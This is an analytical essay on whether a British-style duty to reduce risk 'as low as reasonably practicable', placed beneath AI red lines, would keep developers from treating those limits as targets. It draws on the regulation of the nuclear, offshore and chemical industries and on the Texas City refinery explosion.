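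The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose criminals carried out 100 successful attacks a year before AI, carry out 150 with the models already on sale, and would carry out 155 with a new one. The new model's developer could report an increase of 55 over the period before AI, or of 5 over existing models. The operator of a chemical works has no such choice, because it cannot subtract the risk that the works next door already poses to people nearby.

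Suppose two equally capable models are released on the same day, and either one alone would enable 50 more attacks. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds no risk compared with a market that has only the other model, even though the two together enable 50 more attacks.

A fixed baseline from before AI would avoid this problem, but it gets harder to estimate every year. Jackson and colleagues expect attackers to use AI in ways that leave no obvious trace, so records will no longer show what people can do without it. Researchers may have to recruit volunteers, give a model to only some of them and compare the results. Even so, a regulator would do better with an imprecise fixed baseline than with one that rises whenever a competitor releases something dangerous.

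### Many developers, one public

The societal criterion applies to one industrial activity at a time, which works fairly well when few people live near several dangerous sites. But every AI developer exposes more or less the same people. If ten developers each kept the chance of a catastrophe that killed a million people to 1 in 100 million a year, all ten would meet the extended limit, but the public would face a combined chance of about 1 in 10 million a year.

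Radiation protection offers a partial model for limiting the combined risk from many AI developers. International guidance recommends planning each radiation source so that it gives a member of the public less than a third of the legal dose limit. A regulator could similarly allot each AI developer a share of a total risk limit. It would have to decide how much to reserve for new companies and for foreign developers it cannot control, and no country could set the total alone.

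Google DeepMind says that its framework will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, as Anterola and colleagues record. Common thresholds would help them do so. In April 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cybersecurity and added safeguards, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold to apply to the more capable Mythos Preview. Both models would have crossed a shared threshold, though it would not have limited how many such models companies could release.

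ALARP would not require the regulator to divide a total risk limit among companies, but it would not cap the total risk either. If enough companies entered the market, the combined risk could be intolerable even if each company complied.

### Models that change after release

An AI model can become more dangerous without any change to the model. In the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model processes) improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. New software tools can have a similar effect. A developer could therefore place a model in one of the three regions only for a stated token budget, set of tools and group of users.

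The periodic reviews that HSE expects would work for a company that runs its model on its own servers, because it can act on the findings, for instance by withdrawing a tool. A company that has published the weights cannot recall them, and users may already have removed the safeguards. It would have to forecast what people could later do with the model before publishing it, when forecasts matter most.

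Frequent reviews also require staff. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that risk modelling and AI testing have too few resources to keep up with new dangers.

### Which harms fit

The regions suit AI systems controlling machines that can injure people. If a company uses AI to drive trucks around its warehouses, HSE's limits apply to the workers beside them just as they would with human drivers. The harm is death or injury, one company controls the risk, and a large fleet quickly builds up a record for estimating the rate of injuries and deaths.

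Computer intrusions fit less well. An analyst can count them, but the harm is mostly lost money and data, and HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for deaths. A regulator would need new limits for financial loss. Mass-casualty misuse and loss of control fit only in the unacceptable region, where a regulator could rule out a system because of its possible consequences. The regulator could not justify a line between tolerable and broadly acceptable for either risk, because no one knows how often they would happen.

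Many violations of rights are not levels of risk. If a police force uses facial recognition to track everyone at a protest, people lose privacy every time the system works as intended, and making it more reliable makes the violation more thorough. People who object want to know whether the police may do this at all, and a probability does not help them decide.

The EU's AI Act calls its banned practices "unacceptable risk", but the category is a list of prohibitions. Jackson and colleagues compare such bans to the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, which forbid the weapon instead of managing the danger. The British framework allows similar judgements, since HSE recognises that people may find some hazards morally unacceptable whatever the balance of costs and benefits. But putting mass surveillance in the unacceptable region adds nothing to a ban, because no measurement could move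 it into the tolerable region.

Discrimination fits the three regions only partly. Engineers can measure and reduce the rate at which recruitment software wrongly rejects qualified women. Under ALARP, however, an employer could stop once the next improvement would cost grossly more than it was worth, and a woman rejected because of her sex would still have been wronged. A duty to reduce the rate could supplement her right to equal treatment but not replace it.

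Jackson and colleagues leave bias and job losses outside their study, though they think some of the same questions about method may arise there. A government can measure unemployment and decide how much of it is intolerable, but no single dutyholder could reduce it as low as reasonably practicable, because it results from thousands of employers' lawful decisions.

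## Whether an enforced duty answers the objection

The argument for putting a British-style duty beneath an AI red line has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The duty to reduce risk continues below the line, so a developer that stays below it may still be breaking the law.
2. The developer has to prove that nothing more was reasonably practicable, and being below the line does not prove that.
3. A regulator can refuse permission, or stop the work, until it accepts the proof.
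4. The line therefore no longer marks what suffices.

As a matter of law, the conclusion follows from the first premise alone. The burden of proof and the regulator determine whether companies act on the duty. None of the premises is about public opinion, so it doesn't follow that people will stop treating the line as a mark of decent conduct.

### Why the wording of the duty matters

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Four years later the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to make improvements there. One dispute was about relief valves, which release gas before the pressure in a vessel becomes dangerous. The industry's trade body recommended a performance standard for these valves. BP agreed to meet it for new valves but not for existing ones, because the standard was only a recommendation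 and the old valves at most American refineries did not meet it either.

In *The Need for a General Duty of Care* (2015), Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, uses this dispute to show what ALARP would add. He argues that under an ALARP duty, the court would ask whether BP had done all it reasonably could to reduce the risk, and showing that no rule strictly applied would not help BP.

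BP's point about other refineries might still hold, though. Hopkins also says that courts often look to good industry practice to decide what is reasonably practicable, and a company could cite its competitors' old valves as evidence of that practice. British regulators can answer that common practice is not necessarily good practice, but someone needs the authority to decide whether a particular common practice is good.

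American law contains general duties, but they work differently. The main one requires employers to remove recognised hazards that are "likely to cause death or serious physical harm". Hopkins points out that this duty suits dangerous industries poorly because they rely on several layers of protection. If a company leaves out one layer, an accident becomes more likely but is still unlikely, so the company has not broken the duty.

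An AI developer could benefit from the same gap. Suppose it has three independent safeguards against an agent attacking outside computers, and each misses 1 attack in 20. All three together miss 1 in 8,000. If the developer drops one to save money, the other two miss 1 in 400. The risk is then 20 times higher, but any particular attack will still almost certainly fail. Under ALARP, the developer would have to explain why it dropped the third safeguard.

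A duty can also be too strict to enforce. The law on American offshore drilling requires companies to keep workplaces free from all recognised hazards, whether or not they are likely to cause harm. No drilling rig can meet this requirement, because a blowout is a recognised hazard that companies can reduce but not eliminate. Nobody suggested prosecuting BP under the provision after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and Hopkins calls it a dead letter. A law requiring AI developers to remove every recognised danger would probably go unenforced too.

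### What a regulator adds

Hopkins (2012) lists five features of a working safety case regime in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, a paper based on a talk to American regulators. Companies must manage hazards systematically, involve their workers, make their case to a regulator and obey a general duty of care, and the regulator must be competent, independent and well funded. He thinks these features depend on one another, and that many governments have wrongly assumed that passing the legislation was enough.

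The United States had only the requirements on hazards and worker involvement. After Deepwater Horizon, it required offshore companies to adopt safety management systems, but the director of the offshore regulator said his agency would audit very few of them itself. He wanted companies to manage themselves. This arrangement resembles the frontier AI laws in California and New York, under which companies write safety plans that no regulator has to accept.

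In Hopkins's model, inspectors also have to check on site that the controls described in a company's safety case work. To do this well, they need to understand how accidents happen and be able to talk as equals to the company's risk managers, so governments have to pay them much more than regulatory staff usually earn.

### Law, conduct and approval

The legal claim, that a ban allows whatever it leaves out, is false wherever the duty applies. A developer that stays just short of a red line could still be convicted of failing to install a cheap safeguard. But the duty covers only the harms that Parliament puts within it, and rights violations that are not a matter of risk level would still need their own rules.

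Holmes's bad man would also want to know what happens to companies that ignore the duty. Hopkins thinks prosecutors would find it relatively easy to convict after a disaster, because holding a hazard review is no defence if it missed something a reasonable operator would have found. This threat may be enough to deter a factory owner, but it is weaker for an AI developer whose worst accident might bankrupt the company or kill far more people than any court could compensate for. The power to refuse permission in advance therefore matters more for AI than for most industries.

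The behavioural claim is that companies let risk rise to the limit. A duty changes their incentives only if they expect someone to check whether they have met it. A company that omits a £1 million safeguard saves £1 million if nobody inspects it, but only postpones the expense if an inspector will demand the safeguard at the next review.

The evidence that companies respond to an enforced duty is mixed. American reactor workers receive far less radiation than the limit allows, but Norwegian engineers, who had both a limit and a duty, concentrated on the limit. Rigs in British waters have better fire protection than rigs in the Gulf of Mexico, which Hopkins attributes to the leverage that ALARP gives regulators. He relies partly on a widely circulated paper by a former Shell auditor, so this is informed opinion rather than a controlled comparison.

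Accident statistics are unlikely to settle the question. Hopkins cites a 2006 study, commissioned by HSE, of the British regime for major chemical sites, which found no direct evidence that the regime was reducing the risk of major accidents. The researchers had not expected to find any, because such accidents are too rare. Hopkins relies instead on expert opinion, including that of a former safety case regulator who reported that managers and most workers at hazardous sites thought the regime very successful. The former regulator is not neutral, though he probably knew the sites better than most.

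The duty does least to answer the moral claim that people come to regard anything short of the ban as respectable. It could even make this problem worse. A red line involves no official decision about the conduct it doesn't forbid, but a regulator that accepts a safety case officially decides that the work may go ahead. The company can then publicize the acceptance and leave out any caveats the regulator attached.

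However, the regulator's decision comes with conditions and reasons. If a developer had to publish the safeguards it rejected, with security details removed, a critic could ask why it turned down a particular one, whereas with a bare red line the critic could only ask whether the developer had crossed it.

### "Tolerable" as a stamp of approval

A critic might say that the framework's own vocabulary legitimises risk. Few people outside the field make HSE's distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it, and specialists don't always make it either. Khlaaf and Myers West, for example, summarise the ideas of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, and define a risk threshold as the level above which somebody must act and below which "risks may be accepted". The ceiling-as-floor objection warns against reading a limit this way.

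Regulators could replace the word "tolerable" without changing the duty. HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical sites called one set of risks "uncomfortably high", a phrase that would be hard to use in advertising a product. Regulators could also use a clumsy but accurate label such as "under compulsory reduction".

Who calls a risk tolerable also matters. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with estimating the risk, and that elected and other public decision-makers should judge whether to run it. An AI company that calls its own risk tolerable does both jobs. A public regulator would at least be answerable to somebody else, which would make its judgement more legitimate. That is desirable if the judgement is sound, but if it isn't, a more trusted source will have misled the public.

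### Places to stop below the line

Another worry is that companies will stop reducing risk at a new point, such as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region or recognised good practice. Much of the British evidence supports this. Inspectors seldom press for improvements once a risk is low, and under its draft guidance ONR would tell them not to.

Hopkins reports that when Britain introduced offshore safety cases, its regulator favoured calculating the costs and benefits of each safeguard, but it now relies more on good industry practice as a demonstration of ALARP. He mentions this to reassure Americans who fear that companies will choose their own level of risk. But it also supports the worry, because the closer ALARP comes to meaning good practice, the easier it is for a company to do no more than that.

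The law can still require more. Hopkins cites Martin v Boulton and Paul (1982) for the rule that following industry practice does not guarantee compliance, because a safer method may have been reasonably practicable. HSE likewise says companies must question whether their existing measures are adequate and consider any further practicable ones.

A company that stops at good practice also meets a much stricter standard than one that stops at a red line, because regulators base good practice on what competent companies already do, while campaigners choose red lines to mark conduct that nobody should ever engage in. Regulators can also raise the standard of good practice when better safeguards appear.

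This reply works less well when an industry has only a few companies. BP could point to most of the country's refineries. If only five companies build the most capable AI models and none of them uses a certain monitor, each can say that nobody regards it as good practice. An AI regulator would need to be able to recognise a safeguard as good practice because it works in tests, even if no developer uses it.

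### Whether a rival is a cost

ALARP lets a dutyholder weigh the cost of a safeguard, and AI companies describe the cost of delay as very high. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive", because laboratories must keep showing investors revenue growth. Researchers in ten of the 25 interviews mentioned financial pressure as a reason for companies to release systems that can do AI research.

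How much weight this deserves depends on the rule for counting the cost of delay. Suppose a company's model would earn £50 million a month and a safeguard would delay its release by three months. If customers wait, the company receives £150 million three months late, which costs it about £1.9 million at 5 per cent annual interest. If they go to a rival and never return, it loses the whole £150 million, about 80 times as much. If the safeguard's benefit is worth £5 million, the company would clearly have to accept the delay in the first case but could easily call the cost grossly disproportionate in the second.

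HSE's rules favour the smaller figure for an oil platform, because the oil stays in the ground and can be extracted later. They don't settle which figure to use for a product that may be obsolete in a year, so an AI regulator would have to decide that in advance. There is a good argument for excluding sales lost to rivals, since those sales only move from one company to another and the people at risk are no safer. The loss would also be smaller if every developer faced the same duty, because rivals would often have to wait as well.

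Rivalry between countries is harder to deal with, because a British or American regulator can't make a Chinese developer wait. Khlaaf and Myers West reject appeals to an AI arms race. They point out that Starr, who helped build the first atomic bombs, worked during a real arms race and still based his limit for nuclear power on the risks of ordinary life. He proposed an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, the same as HSE's limit for the public.

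But Starr was writing about power stations, and a government that fears losing a war may not accept the comparison. HSE accepts that what is tolerable may differ in wartime. The best reply is that if national security is a reason to run a greater risk, ministers should say so and answer for it, instead of letting a company count the country's rivalry as part of a safeguard's cost. Above the upper limit, cost is no excuse, so rivalry could not justify an intolerable risk unless ministers changed the limit or made an exception.

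Weighing costs is also difficult when harm crosses borders, because the value assigned to a life varies by country. Hopkins reports an economist's estimates of $9.7 million in Japan and between $0.2 million and $0.9 million in Taiwan. If a poorer country's figure were ten times lower than Taiwan's, a pipeline company using these values could justify spending less than a hundredth as much on protecting people there as in Japan. He thinks this is ethically untenable. An AI developer could harm people in any country, so a regulator would need to use one value for everyone. Otherwise, developers would have more reason to protect people in richer countries.

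### A field with little good practice

Most British employers learn what the duty requires from recognised good practice. AI has much less of it, so a developer might not know what would satisfy the regulator. The courts would not help much at first. Hopkins says numerous cases give fairly clear guidance on what the duty means in particular situations, while HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. Both can be right, since judges have decided many disputes about scaffolding and machine guards without stating a general test. An AI developer could not learn from those cases how much monitoring is enough.

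Developers can easily borrow some good practice from other fields. They can use methods from computer security to protect model weights, and follow other laboratories' rules for isolating dangerous experiments. The duty would help to produce the rest, because each time a regulator accepted or refused a safety case and published its reasons, other developers would learn what was expected.

It would therefore be a mistake to wait for good practice to develop before creating the duty, or to settle what counts as good practice too early. Koessler and colleagues argue that one advantage of risk limits is that they avoid "locking in premature safety measures". If a regulator officially recognised the filters used in 2026 as good practice, developers might keep them long after users had learned to get round them.

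The shortage of reliable numbers may also matter less than it seems. In *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, a paper for a conference of chemical engineers, Miller (2019) argues that even established industries have relied on methods that have barely changed for decades and have significant shortcomings, including the limits of prediction. He concludes that only a well-reasoned argument can demonstrate ALARP soundly in law. A developer without a trustworthy accident frequency could still give such an argument by listing the options, comparing their effects and explaining why it rejected some, but it would need some idea of how its system might fail.

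### A treaty with no regulator

Governments might agree to ban a few kinds of AI conduct and leave everything else to national law. In a country with no capable regulator, the ban would then be the only rule, and the objection would apply in full. Hopkins warns about governments that pass legislation and expect it to work by itself, and this warning applies even more to a treaty.

A treaty could oblige each state to create the regulator as well. The Convention on Nuclear Safety does this for reactors, though it relies on questions from other states to expose a weak regulator. For AI, a few countries matter far more than the rest because they host the companies that build the most capable models. A regulator in a country with no developers could control local use of a model but not its training abroad.

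The United States would be the hardest case. Hopkins wrote in 2012 that Congress was too divided to pass the law an ALARP regime would need, and that the White House budget office rejected new regulations unless officials could show in numbers that the benefits exceeded the costs. Such numbers are hard to produce for a disaster that has not happened. He suggested that the offshore regulator might be able to create the duty on its own by issuing a rule, but left lawyers to work out how.

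If only a ban is achievable, it is still worth having. A state that outlaws self-replicating AI without creating a regulator reduces one danger, and companies would probably be no more careful about other dangers without the ban.

### What rules do that a duty cannot

People who want only firm rules and people who want only a duty to manage risk can both cite Hopkins. In *Failure to Learn*, his 2008 book on the Texas City explosion, he wanted BP to rely more on rules and less on local risk assessment. But in 2015 he wrote that effective regulation must rest ultimately on a general duty of care. In *Risk-management and rule-compliance* (2011), he calls the two approaches complementary. He argues that risk management gives very little guidance to the person who makes the final decision, so companies should turn it into rules where they can. He thinks this is as important for design and investment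 as for daily operations, although more controversial there.

The explosion illustrates his point. All the dead were in or near temporary cabins that the refinery had placed close to a processing unit. A refinery rule required a special analysis for any cabin within 350 feet of such a unit, and the cabin where 11 people died was less than 150 feet away. The engineer who led the safety review misread the form and thought he had already done the analysis. Nobody from the neighbouring unit attended the review meeting. The group discussed the danger of a forklift truck hitting a pedestrian but not of an explosion, although the equipment involved had caused eight serious incidents in ten years.

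Webb (2009) reports in *Prescription* that Hopkins concluded a rule set by head office would have been safer. Local assessors are under pressure to justify what the site already wants to do, and they often lack the expertise to assess the risk, whereas a manager can follow a rule to keep cabins 350 feet away without understanding explosions.

Peter Webb, who worked for a plastics manufacturer, disagreed. He estimated that 5 or 6 of the 22 people in that cabin would probably have died even at 350 feet. The company's handbook set the distance too low, partly because it assumed that a cabin would roll over in a blast without collapsing, but Texas City tied its cabins down against hurricanes. A summer student had pointed this out in 1995, but apparently nobody acted on it. Even the special analysis would have predicted no deaths.

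A contract technician with no training in the subject had judged the cabins unsafe and complained. A senior manager checked that somebody had completed the paperwork, then replied that the cabins complied with site policy and the matter was out of his hands, although he had the authority to move them. This is an example of the ceiling-as-floor objection, because the manager treated compliance with the rule, as he understood it, as proof that the cabins were safe enough.

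Webb notes that moving a cabin beyond the reach of a blast is often cheap, so reducing the risk as low as reasonably practicable means eliminating it. The duty would have led to the right decision at Texas City, but only if someone competent had considered the risk. Following the rule would have been a poor solution, but it would have halved the deaths in the cabin without anyone needing to think about explosions. The refinery needed a firm minimum distance and a duty to move the cabins further away when that cost little.

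Staff who work with AI systems need rules for the same reason. A technician who starts a hacking test at midnight can't calculate whether blocking the agent's internet access is reasonably practicable. Senior engineers should work that out beforehand and give the technician an instruction, such as never to run the test on a connected machine. Red lines are useful because people can apply them when they are tired or in a hurry, or when a manager wants a result.

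Rules also need someone who can correct them. Webb describes a study of maintenance at four nuclear plants in France and the United States. Workers at Diablo Canyon in California followed procedures to the letter and sent any faulty one to an engineer, who could change it immediately. The plant employed as many of these engineers as maintenance foremen, which was expensive. Workers at Bugey in France adjusted the procedures informally and relied on their long training. The researcher found no statistically significant difference in performance between the sites, though four plants are too few to show much.

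People can also evade a rule by redescribing what they are doing. Another company rule prohibited new equipment that vented directly into the air. In 1997 the refinery replaced the entire drum and vent that later released the fuel, and managers called this a replacement, not a new installation. An AI developer could avoid a review of "new models" by calling its next model an update. Relabelling would not avoid a general duty, because the risk is the same whatever the developer calls the model.

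### Other remedies for the same fault

A duty like ALARP is not the only way to stop a limit from becoming a target. The table compares it with four alternatives.

| Remedy | Where a developer can stop | What the state has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| More prohibitions | Just outside the longer list | Inspectors who can recognise each forbidden act |
| A safety margin | At the limit less the margin | Checks on the developer's measurements |
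| Limits that tighten on a schedule | At the current limit | Governments that keep to the schedule |
| A general duty without a line | Where the next safeguard costs too much | A regulator able to judge risks and costs |
| A line with ALARP beneath it | At the same point, but never above the line | The same regulator |

Adding prohibitions works well for harms that are wrong in any amount, such as tracking everyone at a protest. It works less well for accidents, because nobody can list every way a system might fail. Even with OSHA's extensive, detailed regulations, employers can argue that a particular rule doesn't apply to their situation, as BP did.

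A safety margin protects against measurement errors, but it only moves the limit, so a developer still has an incentive to stop there. If the law allowed one breach of an outside computer every 10 years and required a tenfold margin, a developer could stop at one every 100 years, even if a free software update would cut the risk to one every 1,000 years.

Limits that tighten on a schedule would push companies to keep improving, and an inspector could check compliance with little argument. But officials would have to guess how fast safeguards will improve. If a limit of one breach in 10 years halved every two years, it would take 14 years to fall below one breach in 1,000 years. Until then, a developer could lawfully leave out the free update. If safeguards improved more slowly than officials expected, companies would lobby for a delay. Schedules also slip. The handbook with the 350-foot distance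 was about five years overdue for revision when the refinery exploded.

Aven and Vinnem favoured a general duty without a fixed limit for Norway's platforms because engineers can't aim for a limit that doesn't exist. British law comes close to this, since the 1974 Act has no number and most of the limits on risk are guidance. The disadvantage is that no risk is too great if reducing it costs enough. Koessler and colleagues think that fixed limits also prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. A developer that has already spent a billion pounds on training a model would be especially prone to such reasoning.

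A line with ALARP beneath it deals with most of these faults, but it needs a more skilled regulator than the alternatives do. A country that can't staff one would probably do better with strict limits that tighten on a schedule, because an inspector with a checklist could enforce them.

### What reactors have and AI lacks

For British reactors and offshore platforms, all three premises are largely true. But enforcement is uneven. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, for example, reductions in purely societal risk were voluntary. An AI regulator that copied this policy would be weakest against the dangers that worry campaigners most. The nuclear regime would be a better model, because ONR sets targets for accidents that kill 100 people or more.

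None of the premises yet holds in full for the most capable AI models. Even the EU's duty to reduce risk as far as technically feasible does not cover general-purpose models as such, and a developer does not need permission to release one.

The burden of proof would be the easiest part to write into law, though its effects are the hardest to predict. A reactor operator knows how a pump fails and can explain why a second pump is enough. A developer that can't explain its model's behavior would often fail to prove that it had done all that was practicable. A strict regulator might then refuse most new models, while a lenient one would soon accept arguments that neither it nor the developer could check.

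The regulator would also need to know about the models it was meant to regulate. A nuclear reactor is hard to build in secret, and its operator needs a licence before construction starts. But an AI developer can train a model on its own computers and use it internally before anyone outside the company knows it exists. A power to refuse permission would therefore have little effect unless developers had to notify the regulator before they started.
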